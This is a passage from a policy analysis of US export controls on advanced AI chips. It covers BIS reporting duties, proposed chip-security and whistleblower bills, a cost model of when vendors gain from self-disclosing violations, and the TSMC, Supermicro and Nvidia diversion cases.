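Commerce already requires some companies to report on their customers. The foundry rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, covers contract chip manufacturers that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not yet approved. They must collect identifying information about each designer and report to BIS every quarter, even if they suspect nothing. BIS can then look for front companies across several manufacturers' reports, which no single manufacturer could do. The November 2026 rule uses a similar method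 for sales to some American-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

An older duty is closer to reporting misconduct. US antiboycott rules require American companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a customer asks them to support a foreign boycott that the United States does not approve, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. *Export Enforcement*, the bureau's review of 2023, explains that BIS changed the reporting form that year so that companies must name the party that made the request. BIS also fined Regal Beloit FZE, a foreign subsidiary of an American company, $283,500 for 84 violations related to a Saudi customer's requests. BIS therefore has experience making exporters report what their customers do, at least when the customer has put the request in writing.

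Banks have the broadest duty. They must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, cannot tell the customer about the report, and are legally protected if the customer sues over it. A bank may therefore have to report a payment for diverted servers even when the company that built them does not.

### Two bills aimed at chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require makers of advanced chips to equip them with location verification before export. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips would also have to report promptly to BIS credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the authorised location, has gone to a different user, or has been the target of tampering.

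This is a smaller change for licence holders than it first appears, because they already have to correct statements in their applications, where the location and end user are among the most important facts. The bill would make that duty explicit and extend it to tampering. It would also give vendors better information, since a failed location check is much harder to dismiss than a rumour about a warehouse. But it would not clearly cover a vendor that lawfully sold chips without any authorisation, which is the gap described above. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap by requiring licences for more sales.

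The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would instead pay people to come forward. It would create an award programme at BIS that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps to collect. A penalty under ECRA would be enough by itself to support an award, which would fill the gap left by the Treasury programme. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million, the award would be between about $25 million and $76 million.

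Awards on that scale would affect a vendor even if it never received one, because it could not rely on its staff to keep quiet about a customer if one of them might earn millions by speaking up. The bill would work less well against small smugglers with no assets. A whistleblower gets a share only of what the government collects, so the people most likely to know about these smugglers would have the least financial reason to report them.

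### Should vendors have to report diversion?

The argument for a duty to report is that vendors often learn of diversion before the government does. A repair request or a software connection can show a vendor where a server is, and BIS has no similar way to locate machines in foreign data centres. Under the present rules, the vendor can choose whether to pass this information to OEE, and it has little to gain from doing so.

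A duty to report would also make reporting easier for honest vendors. A server maker that volunteers information about a distributor has chosen to harm a business partner, and other distributors may hear of it. If every vendor had to report, the distributor could not avoid being reported by moving its orders to a less scrupulous American competitor. It could still turn to a foreign supplier, although the EAR also cover many chips made abroad.

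The strongest objection to requiring these reports is that companies would report too much. If they were penalized for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, their lawyers would tell them to report every customer with a new website or a short purchase history. BIS's enforcement staff already have more leads than they can handle. Thousands of defensive reports could bury the few with specific details, such as a warehouse and a shipping date, and honest customers, especially small firms run by people of Chinese origin, would come under suspicion.

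If vendors have to report only what they know, a duty could also discourage them from checking their customers. A vendor might hand all repairs to distributors and stop collecting the diagnostic data that would reveal a server's location. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the checks as well as the report, as the Chip Security Act would do with location verification.

A mandatory reporting rule could force a vendor to send BIS facts proving that it ignored a warning sign, because companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. Banks are protected from their customers' lawsuits when they report. Vendors would need the same protection, along with a clear rule on whether a required report preserves credit for self-disclosure. Lawmakers should direct the reports to Commerce, because the Justice Department does not treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company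 already had a duty to make it to that department.

These objections are much stronger against a general duty to report suspicion than against a narrow one. A narrow duty could require vendors to report specific events involving advanced chips, such as a serial number turning up in a prohibited country or a data centre refusing to show that it still has the machines. Such events are rare enough for OEE to investigate and clear enough for a vendor's staff to recognise. This duty would miss smugglers who keep their servers offline and never ask for a repair, so the government would still need whistleblowers inside the companies that buy and move the chips.

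## Whether disclosure pays for a chip vendor

A company that finds its own export violation pays D if it discloses, and S if it stays silent and the government finds out. If p is the probability that the government finds out, silence costs p × S on average, so disclosure is cheaper when p is greater than D/S. A server maker that would pay $10 million after disclosing and $40 million after getting caught would expect to pay less by disclosing if it puts the chance of getting caught above 25 per cent.

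### The break-even point under the penalty matrix

In the earlier example, a server maker made ten unlicensed shipments of $5 million each. The ceiling on its base penalty, and therefore the break-even point, depends on when the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) would class the case as egregious. The last column applies the pending bill that would raise the statutory maximum from twice to four times the transaction value.

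| When OEE would class the case as egregious | Ceiling with disclosure | Ceiling if caught | Disclosure pays if p is above | Same, under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $25 million | $50 million | 50% | 50% |
| Whether or not the company discloses | $50 million | $100 million | 50% | 50% |
| Only if the company stays silent | $25 million | $100 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| Only if the company discloses | $50 million | $50 million | 100%, so it never pays | 200%, so it never pays |

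Failing to disclose is an aggravating factor, so it could lead to a case being classed as egregious. Disclosure could have the same result if it reveals incriminating messages from an overseas office that agents would never have found.

The company can't know in advance which row applies, but it can average the rows, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the server maker sees a 30 per cent chance of an egregious finding if it discloses and a 60 per cent chance if it gets caught. Its average penalty ceilings are then $32.5 million and $80 million, so disclosure pays if the chance of discovery is above 41 per cent.

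These figures are ceilings, and actual penalties can be far lower. If OEE treated the server maker as it treated GlobalFoundries, which paid about 6 per cent of its ceiling, disclosing would cost $1.5 million and would be worthwhile at a 3 per cent chance of discovery. But Seagate, which did not disclose, paid only 27 per cent of the value of its sales. At that rate, getting caught would cost the server maker $13.5 million. Even if discovery were certain, silence would then be cheaper than disclosing and paying a Bosch-sized penalty of $25 million.

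### How likely the government is to find out

Nobody has measured how often the government discovers export violations. The nearest figure for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how much computing power smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI assumed that indictments and press investigations had revealed between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion, with a median of 25 per cent. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent).

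At 25 per cent, the server maker would break even by disclosing only if silence made the case egregious. In every other row of the table, disclosing would lose it money. But the chance that someone notices a diversion differs from the chance that OEE penalises a particular vendor. Agents who find servers in Shenzhen still have to trace them back through several companies and show that the vendor broke a rule. However, Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, so some violations that look safe today will surface later.

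A vendor with one large suspicious customer is probably also more exposed than one whose chips are diverted a few dozen at a time. Two alleged diversions, involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro and chips imported by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court. The rest of the list is about ten smaller cases, although reporters found more than 70 distributors selling the chips in China in 2024.

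The chance of discovery also depends on how long the government has to bring a case, which is generally five years. A 25 per cent chance over five years is about 5.6 per cent a year. A pending bill in Congress would extend the period to ten years, over which the same yearly risk would add up to 44 per cent. For a vendor that stays silent about a sale made in December 2026, the risk also depends on who runs export enforcement as late as 2031 and how many agents they have.

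### What BIS can investigate

BIS's enforcement unit received $122 million in fiscal year 2026, up 40 per cent from $87 million in 2025. BIS had asked for an increase of $106 million and got about a third of it. Roll Call reports that the request for 2027 would pay for 290 more export enforcement staff. The Office of Management and Budget described the $215 million increase it sought for the whole bureau as the largest in BIS's history.

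These sums are small next to the trade that BIS polices. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, about 29 times the enforcement unit's 2025 funding. Earlier budget increases also went largely to other work. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Of that increase, 60 per cent came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on controls on Russia and a new office on technology supply chains.

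But chip vendors probably face a higher risk than the average exporter. Peters told Congress that his unit had focused on the cases most likely to deter others, and he cited recent chip-smuggling indictments in Texas and Florida. He also admitted that violators "exploit our limited numbers" by diverting more goods through more complicated networks.

More money would not help if officials blocked the investigations. *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CBS News reporting that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. Interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others frustrated investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". If these insider accounts are right, a vendor that kept quiet in 2025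 had less to fear from OEE than the bureau's public warnings suggested.

The transfers to the FBI could still hurt that vendor, because an FBI inquiry can make it lose disclosure credit at both departments long before it hears of any investigation. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between BIS's hold on certain Supermicro shipments and the indictment that made the allegations public.

### Who else might find out

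Journalists, researchers and employees can discover a diversion without help from BIS. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade statistics can also reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Investigators can't identify the seller from such a gap, but they can use it to decide which customs records to request.

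An analyst can also take apart a Chinese server and examine its chips. This may be the greatest danger for a contract manufacturer that has unknowingly made chips for a front company, because a chip's construction can point to the factory that made it. A server maker faces more risk from a photograph of a serial number or a warehouse worker seeking a whistleblower award.

Any of these people could prompt a government inquiry before the company decides whether to disclose, and the company would then lose the lower penalty ceiling.

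### What the economics of self-reporting predicts

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies this choice from the government's side. It adds self-reporting to the standard economic model, in which an authority catches only some offenders. Offenders who report pay slightly less than the average cost of staying silent, p × S, so they have a reason to come forward. Breaking the rules becomes hardly more tempting, because the expected cost is almost the same. The authority saves the expense of finding those who report, and they avoid the risk of a larger penalty.

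For export controls, this means the discount for disclosure should match the chance of escaping detection. If three-quarters of violators escape, the discount has to be about 75 per cent. BIS's matrix takes 50 per cent off within each class, which is enough only for companies that think they are more likely than not to get caught. The discount reaches 75 per cent if staying silent turns an ordinary case into an egregious one. On Epoch AI's median assumption, the threat of an egregious finding therefore matters more than the advertised discount, but BIS has never promised to carry out that threat.

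BIS could instead reduce penalties for companies that disclose. But in Kaplow and Shavell's model, reducing the penalty below the average cost of staying silent makes violations cheaper overall, so vendors would have less reason to check their buyers carefully.

The model fits BIS's system imperfectly. A company that reports to OEE doesn't know what it will pay, because the penalty could be anything from nothing to the ceiling or more. This makes disclosure much less appealing to a cautious company. OEE also saves less work than the model assumes, since it assigns an agent and a lawyer to every significant disclosure, although they can start from the company's own account.

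The model also concerns offenders who know what they have done, whereas a vendor that sold to a disguised Chinese subsidiary may not know. Suppose the chance of discovery is 25 per cent and deliberate silence would make the case egregious. At the penalty ceilings, if the server maker audits its sales, it pays $25 million if it discloses and an average of $25 million if it stays silent. If it never audits, it pays an average of only $12.5 million, because it has not deliberately stayed silent.

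BIS tries to counter the incentive not to investigate by treating self-blinding and ignored warning signs as aggravating factors. A company that doesn't investigate may also keep making illegal shipments, each of which adds to the penalty. But under the penalty formula, a vendor that saw no red flags and has stopped selling to the customer is better off not investigating its past sales.

### Costs outside the formula

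Disclosing has costs besides the penalty. The company has to pay lawyers to review years of exports, and it may lose the orders of any distributor it names. It will probably also have to spend more on compliance. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) calls Bosch's remedial work, including 66 new compliance staff, a useful benchmark for other companies. At an assumed $150,000 each per year, those employees would cost about $10 million annually. A company that gets caught would face many of the same expenses, which therefore add to both D and S.

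Disclosure also reduces other risks, but does not remove them. A company that gets caught without disclosing might lose its export privileges, and if its staff acted willfully, it also risks prosecution with no prospect of a declination.

The managers who decide whether to disclose may have different interests from the company. A declination covers only the company, so a sales director who approved illegal shipments gains nothing from it, and the disclosure may supply evidence against the director. A board that wants an unbiased decision should exclude anyone involved in the sales.

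Shareholders can also sue. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, faces at least four investor lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The investors allege that the company and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, misled them about its relationship with Megaspeed, which the United States is investigating for chip smuggling. In other suits, filed on the company's behalf, shareholders accuse officers and directors of failing to protect the business. Nvidia's board has opened an independent investigation, and the company is delaying its quarterly report.

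The fall in Nvidia's shares, which lost up to $2 trillion in value before they began to recover, is a poor measure of what an export violation costs. Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export control laws, and the fall followed news of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities claim to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The investors still have to prove fraud, and the timing of the fall could make it hard for them to collect damages, according to a Stanford law professor cited by The Straits Times.

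Congress can also impose burdens on a vendor. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under BIS's penalty formula, all of this would count as zero unless BIS found a violation.

### A designer, a server maker and a reseller

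Because of these costs, the financial case for disclosure differs between sellers. Suppose a large chip designer, a server maker and a small reseller each made the same ten unlicensed shipments by mistake, and OEE would class none of the cases as egregious. In the table, the penalties are the ceilings from the matrix, and every other figure is an assumption. The reseller has only $2 million in assets, so it can't pay more than that.

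| Cost in $ million | Large designer | Server maker | Small reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If it discloses** | | | |
| Penalty | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| Lawyers and lost orders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lawsuits and other public damage | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 35 | 2 |
| **If it gets caught** | | | |
| Penalty | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Lawyers and lost orders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lawsuits, public damage or lost export privileges | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
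| Total | 1,060 | 70 | 2 |
| **Disclosure pays if p is above** | 13% | 50% | 100%, so it never pays |

The designer should disclose even if discovery is fairly unlikely, because the penalty is a minor part of what it stands to lose. That result depends on how much damage a disclosure does when it becomes public. The table puts this damage at a tenth of the damage from getting caught. If it were half, the break-even chance of discovery would rise to about 50 per cent. OEE's letters closing minor or doubtful cases are private, which limits the damage, but any settlement is public.

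For the server maker, the extra costs on each side happen to cancel out, so its decision depends on the penalty. If silence would make the case egregious, the company's total cost of getting caught rises to $120 million and the break-even point falls to 29 per cent. The $10 million for lost export privileges is a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 million in profit. A server maker that sells mostly abroad, or that thinks a denial order is more likely, has a stronger reason to disclose.

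A lower maximum penalty doesn't help the reseller, since either penalty would ruin it. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme relies on the offender being able to pay the penalty for silence. OEE can suspend a penalty for a company that can't afford it, so an honest reseller might still come forward, hoping to pay nothing. But it may not know how, because the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026). A reseller that set out to smuggle chips has even less reason to disclose, since its owner could go to prison and can try to start again under another name.

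### When only the customer broke the rules

A vendor that sold its servers lawfully faces no penalty for staying silent about a customer's diversion, so a penalty discount gives it no financial reason to report. Any such reason has to come from the other costs of silence. Suppose a server maker would lose $3 million in profit by reporting a distributor, and would suffer $10 million in damage if it emerged that the company had known and said nothing. Reporting pays if the chance of that happening is above 30 per cent. For a chip designer that would lose the same profit but suffer $1 billion in damage, reporting pays if the chance is above 0.3 per cent.

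Nvidia's position shows why a large chip designer might see a benefit in disclosure. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's defence is that it did not know about the smuggling, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told the company. Huang has also confirmed under oath that he knew of evidence of diversion by early 2026. A vendor in that position would be better off if it had a dated report to OEE from the week it first saw the evidence.

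The same report would also establish when the vendor knew, so a vendor with doubts about its own files may prefer to stay silent even when the customer is clearly guilty. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS received 33 per cent more third-party reports from industry in fiscal year 2023, but these were tips about competitors, which did not lose the reporting company any customers.

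## What chip companies have reported so far

According to the break-even calculation, a vendor that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught will often save money by not disclosing a violation. BIS can't count the vendors that don't disclose. It knows how many do, but it has published percentages instead of totals, and apparently no figures since September 2024.

### Disclosure counts

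Between April 2023 and September 2024, BIS gave four figures, each showing a change from an earlier period. The April 2023 figure comes from Axelrod's announcement that BIS would penalise non-disclosure, quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* gives the years covered by the January 2024 figures.

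| Date | What BIS compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | All self-disclosures, before and after the June 2022 memorandum | No material change |
| January 2024 | Self-disclosures of potentially serious violations, fiscal 2023 against fiscal 2022 | Up 80% |
| January 2024 | Reports about other companies, same years | Up 33% |
| September 2024 | Significant self-disclosures, the 12 months after BIS announced its policies against the 12 months before | Up nearly 30% |

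The flat total and the 80 per cent rise do not conflict, because serious cases may be a small part of all disclosures. It is harder to tell whether the April 2023 threat to penalise silence caused the rise. Suppose companies disclosed serious violations at the 2022 rate until BIS made the threat. To end the fiscal year 80 per cent up, they would then have had to disclose at about 2.8 times that rate for the last five and a half months. Whether this fits the September 2024 figure depends on which announcement BIS was counting from:

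- **April 2023.** The burst would account for nearly all the disclosures in the 12 months that BIS counted, leaving almost none for the following winter. That is implausible, so the rise probably began before the threat.
- **June 2022.** The burst would produce a rise of about 36 per cent over BIS's 12 months, fairly close to the figure it published. The threat could then explain the increase.

Axelrod gave no more specific period for the increase than "since we put these policies in place", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Outlines Export Enforcement Priorities*.

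The closest figures to a total number of disclosures are estimates in the notices BIS publishes when it collects information from the public. In *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023), BIS estimated that 180 respondents a year would each spend ten hours on a disclosure. In *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), it estimated 660 respondents at just under three hours each, or 1,870 hours in total, but it combined self-disclosures with tips about others. If BIS still expects 180 disclosures at ten hours each, 70 hours remain for 480 tips, or about nine minutes per tip, which is plausible for an online form. BIS doesn't publish the split, and both estimates are forecasts of paperwork, not counts of disclosures received.

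Even so, they suggest that the percentages may reflect small numbers of disclosures. If companies made 180 disclosures in fiscal 2022 and a fifth were serious, an 80 per cent rise would mean about 29 more serious disclosures across all exporting industries.

BIS used to publish more about the outcomes of disclosures. It found no violation in 55 per cent of those it resolved in fiscal year 2005 and sent a warning letter in 42 per cent, according to an archived BIS page. If the other 3 per cent all led to penalties and the same share held today, 180 disclosures a year would lead to five or six penalties.

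The enforcement summary in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures, but does not give the number of disclosures or tips. Elsewhere, the report breaks down requests to join foreign boycotts by country, including 1,431 from Malaysia. Congress sets the topics for the report, and self-disclosure is not one of them.

BIS also lists each civil settlement without noting whether the company disclosed the violation, though readers can sometimes guess by comparing the penalty with the value of the exports. Andritz, an engineering company, paid $1,577,397.18 over exports to Russia worth $3,154,794.36. That is exactly half, the maximum for a disclosed, non-egregious violation, so Andritz probably disclosed the violation.

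### Where agents get their leads

BIS also gets information from sources besides self-disclosures and company tips, and it publishes better numbers for some of these other sources. The figures below come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, except for the bank reports, which Axelrod described in a January 2024 speech posted on the BIS website.

| Source | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|
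| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,509 in fiscal 2023 | A quarter led to follow-up, such as a licence denial or an investigation |
| Bank reports marked as possible export evasion | More than 500 reviewed by January 2024 | BIS acted on nearly 20% |
| Project Guardian | 37 leads in fiscal 2023 | Not published |
| Companies' tips about others | Not published | Not published |

Project Guardian is the closest match to the reports that chip vendors might make. Under this programme, BIS warns manufacturers about smuggling networks that want their goods and asks for help in spotting suspicious orders. The 37 leads (alerts to agents about suspicious transactions) cover all the products in the programme, so probably few involved AI chips. BIS also sent its first "red flag" letters that year, telling American companies which third parties were supplying their goods to Russia.

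The Bosch case suggests that a company that notices a problem may raise it only with the business involved. According to Holland & Knight, several outside companies asked Bosch or its subsidiary, years before the sales stopped, whether the Huawei rule applied. Bosch still earned credit for a voluntary disclosure, so either none of these companies had told the government or no agency had opened an inquiry into what they said.

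### The main chip episodes

The table separates what is established in three prominent cases from what is still in dispute.

| Episode | Who found it | Established | Alleged or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | A firm that takes electronics apart | A TSMC-made chip was in a Huawei AI processor | Whether TSMC broke US rules |
| Supermicro servers | Investigators, according to the FBI and BIS | Prosecutors have charged three people | Whether they diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China |
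| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Unclear, though Bloomberg published the import figures | Nvidia counted fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Bloomberg says it imported | Whether the other chips went to China |

### TSMC reports a customer

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chip manufacturer. TSMC has said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Reuters reported that TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose chip matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

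This is the clearest public example of a chip vendor reporting diversion, although an outsider found the diversion first. TSMC had manufactured the chip and had the customer's orders on file, but it seems to have learned where the chip ended up from TechInsights, which had examined a Huawei processor in its laboratory. TSMC's report was still useful to the government because TSMC could identify the customer, which TechInsights could not do by examining the chip. BIS issued the foundry rule three months later.

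In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* (Carlson and Huneke, 2025), an article for the Export Compliance Training Institute, called this "a big jump" and compared it with the penalties in foreign bribery cases. No penalty of that size had followed by spring 2026. BIS's annual report, which mentions events up to March 2026, ranked Applied Materials' $252 million penalty as the second-largest civil penalty BIS had ever imposed without a parallel criminal one, after Seagate's. It is unclear whether the TSMC inquiry is still open.

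The reported figure is hard to reconcile with full credit for disclosure. BIS can fine a company at most twice the value of the exports, so a $1 billion penalty requires sales of at least $500 million. If OEE accepted TSMC's notice as voluntary, the base penalty could not exceed the value of the sales in an egregious case, or half their value otherwise. The sales would then have to be worth at least $1 billion in an egregious case or $2 billion otherwise, unless OEE added to the base penalty for aggravating factors.

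TSMC could argue that its notice qualified for credit at Commerce, where a forthcoming publication does not by itself disqualify a company. Prosecutors would probably be less generous, as they were with Extreme Networks. TSMC may also have had no violation to disclose, depending on what it knew about Sophgo. Other manufacturers will probably note the outcome. If TSMC reported within days and still paid $1 billion, a company in the same position might decide to wait for BIS to contact it.

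### Supermicro and the dummy servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS describes one of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, as a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of the company. The allegations have not been proved in court, and the indictment does not charge Supermicro.

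The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the defendants used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If this is true, the dummies could have made the real servers appear to be where the paperwork put them. BIS made 1,786 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2025 and also recommends site visits to vendors. Either kind of visit could miss a diversion if inspectors count machines without testing them or matching their serial numbers.

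The case also shows a limit of policies that reward companies for disclosing. Senior managers have to authorise a disclosure to OEE, and a vendor's director who was involved in the smuggling, as prosecutors allege here, would have a strong motive to hide the compliance department's findings from the rest of the board. A larger discount on the company's penalty would not change that motive. An employee seeking a whistleblower award, or an outside inspector, could expose the smuggling without the director's approval.

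BIS said its enforcement office co-led the investigation, and it had held certain Supermicro shipments long before the indictment. It is not publicly known whether Supermicro reported anything to the government before then.

### No public credit for a tip

On 1 October 2026 prosecutors in Los Angeles announced charges against the owner of a California technology company. The Justice Department's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $300 million of AI servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. John Eisenberg, the head of NSD, also mentions dummy servers in the announcement, but his statement repeats his March comment almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that the second case involved them.

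In neither case have officials publicly credited a vendor or distributor with a tip. Eisenberg, a senior FBI official and the US attorney in New York all commented on the investigation in March without crediting one, though the FBI official did mention working with "private sector" partners in future. The best-known company to get public credit for helping against someone else is still the freight forwarder Cargosave, which had its own violations to settle.

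Chip companies may have helped investigators without any public record of it. Prosecutors have good reasons to protect a source, especially one that still does business with the suspects' contacts. BIS's policy also keeps most tips out of public view, because a company receives credit only if BIS later penalises it for something else. A vendor that reported a distributor in 2024 and has never broken the rules would not appear in any settlement.

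However, this secrecy weakens the incentive to report, because other vendors can't see that a tip led to an arrest or that BIS treated the reporting company well afterwards. BIS could publish how many tips it receives from industry and how many lead to a case, without identifying anyone.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia says that it complies with export controls and did not know about the smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He has since confirmed under oath that he knew of such evidence by early 2026. Both statements can be true if he learned of the evidence in between. The timing matters because what Nvidia knew affects whether it could lawfully keep selling to a suspicious customer or servicing that customer's machines.

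The main dispute concerns Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore, because Bloomberg's figure for its imports is about 50,000 processors higher than Nvidia's count at its sites. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the chips went to China, since Megaspeed could have stored some elsewhere or resold them lawfully. Nvidia's count shows that a chip designer can check where a large customer keeps its processors, at least when the customer cooperates.

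Coverage of the Senate hearing does not make clear whether or when Nvidia reported Megaspeed to OEE. A senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, but any letters Nvidia sent to the department would be more useful for judging the disclosure policies. If Nvidia reported Megaspeed promptly, the case would be an important example of a vendor reporting a valuable customer without a legal duty to do so.

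A separate accusation concerns sales that the government approved. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said on 19 November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 advanced AI chips to firms with ties to China's armed forces. If the committee is right, the exports were authorised rather than diverted, and Nvidia would have nothing to disclose unless it gave false information to get the approval, broke its terms, or learned that the chips had gone to someone else. The figure is therefore better evidence of what the Commerce Department was willing to permit than of whether companies report violations.

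### Do the policies bring in reports?

In January 2024 Axelrod, who designed most of the policies, said they were working in "at least three different ways", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Announces Self Disclosure Updates*. He said BIS was receiving more disclosures of serious violations and more reports about other companies than ever before, and was resolving minor cases faster. The faster handling is the easiest of these to credit to his changes, because BIS controls it directly.

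His successors tend to measure success by penalties. The opening summary of BIS's 2025 report lists large fines and prosecutions but does not mention an increase in disclosures. BIS reports $324 million in penalties for calendar year 2025, of which $108 million was civil and $216 million was criminal. The civil amount is smaller than Kessler's comparison with 2026 would suggest, and Cadence alone accounts for $95 million of it. These figures show that BIS can impose a very large fine, but not how it treats the typical company that comes forward.

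Some practitioners doubt that BIS has enough staff to follow up on the information it gets. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) quotes a former agent named Pearce, who said BIS should have 100 or even 500 more agents than the roughly 150 it had at the time. Pearce welcomed a change BIS made in October 2023 to how it judges agents' work, which was meant to favour serious cases. Agents used to get the same credit for a warning letter as for a criminal conviction, which gave them a reason to prefer easy cases.

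That change may matter to a vendor considering a tip about a distributor. The vendor could lose a customer by reporting, and the tip is likely to lead to a long investigation in another country, the kind of case the old measure discouraged. If agents are now more willing to pursue such cases, the vendor has a better chance of seeing some result. But closing a case quickly can also reassure a company that disclosed a modest mistake, so BIS still needs to keep its promise of fast answers to those companies.

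Lawyers' advice has remained cautious since BIS began fining some companies that disclose. Troutman Pepper Locke contrasted the Exyte penalty with the old assurance that nearly all disclosures end in letters. The 2005 figures support that assurance, but they are more than 20 years old and don't cover advanced chips. BIS has not published how many disclosures about sales to China ended in a letter, which a lawyer advising a chip vendor today would want to know.

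In September 2026, the think tank CSIS argued that rising penalties and slower government training had made companies' own compliance programmes "more critical than ever". In a second CSIS analysis that November, Powers presented four steps, from experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia, to keep the compliance burden manageable while the Commerce Department emphasises enforcement. Compliance also affects disclosure, because a company that misunderstands a rule doesn't know that it has anything to report. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary and Bosch were both in that position. Training might have led them to disclose earlier, but a penalty discount or a threat would not have.

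BIS's figures only partly support the view that the department is withdrawing from industry. Its licensing office answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 per cent more than the year before. But companies that enquire already suspect a problem, and BIS has to initiate contact with the others. Its enforcement office did so 1,813 times in fiscal year 2023, but the bureau left the equivalent figure out of its enforcement summary for 2025.

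The published disclosure cases in the chip industry mostly involve mistakes of this sort, or less sensitive products. The wafers that GlobalFoundries sent to a listed company, Integra's transistors and Bosch's sensors were all in low-control categories. No company in these cases disclosed its own unlicensed sale of advanced AI chips. OEE may still be investigating such cases, or may have closed them privately with letters, though that seems unlikely for goods this sensitive. Vendors may also have made few such sales by mistake, because designers and large server makers screen AI chip orders more carefully than orders for ordinary parts.
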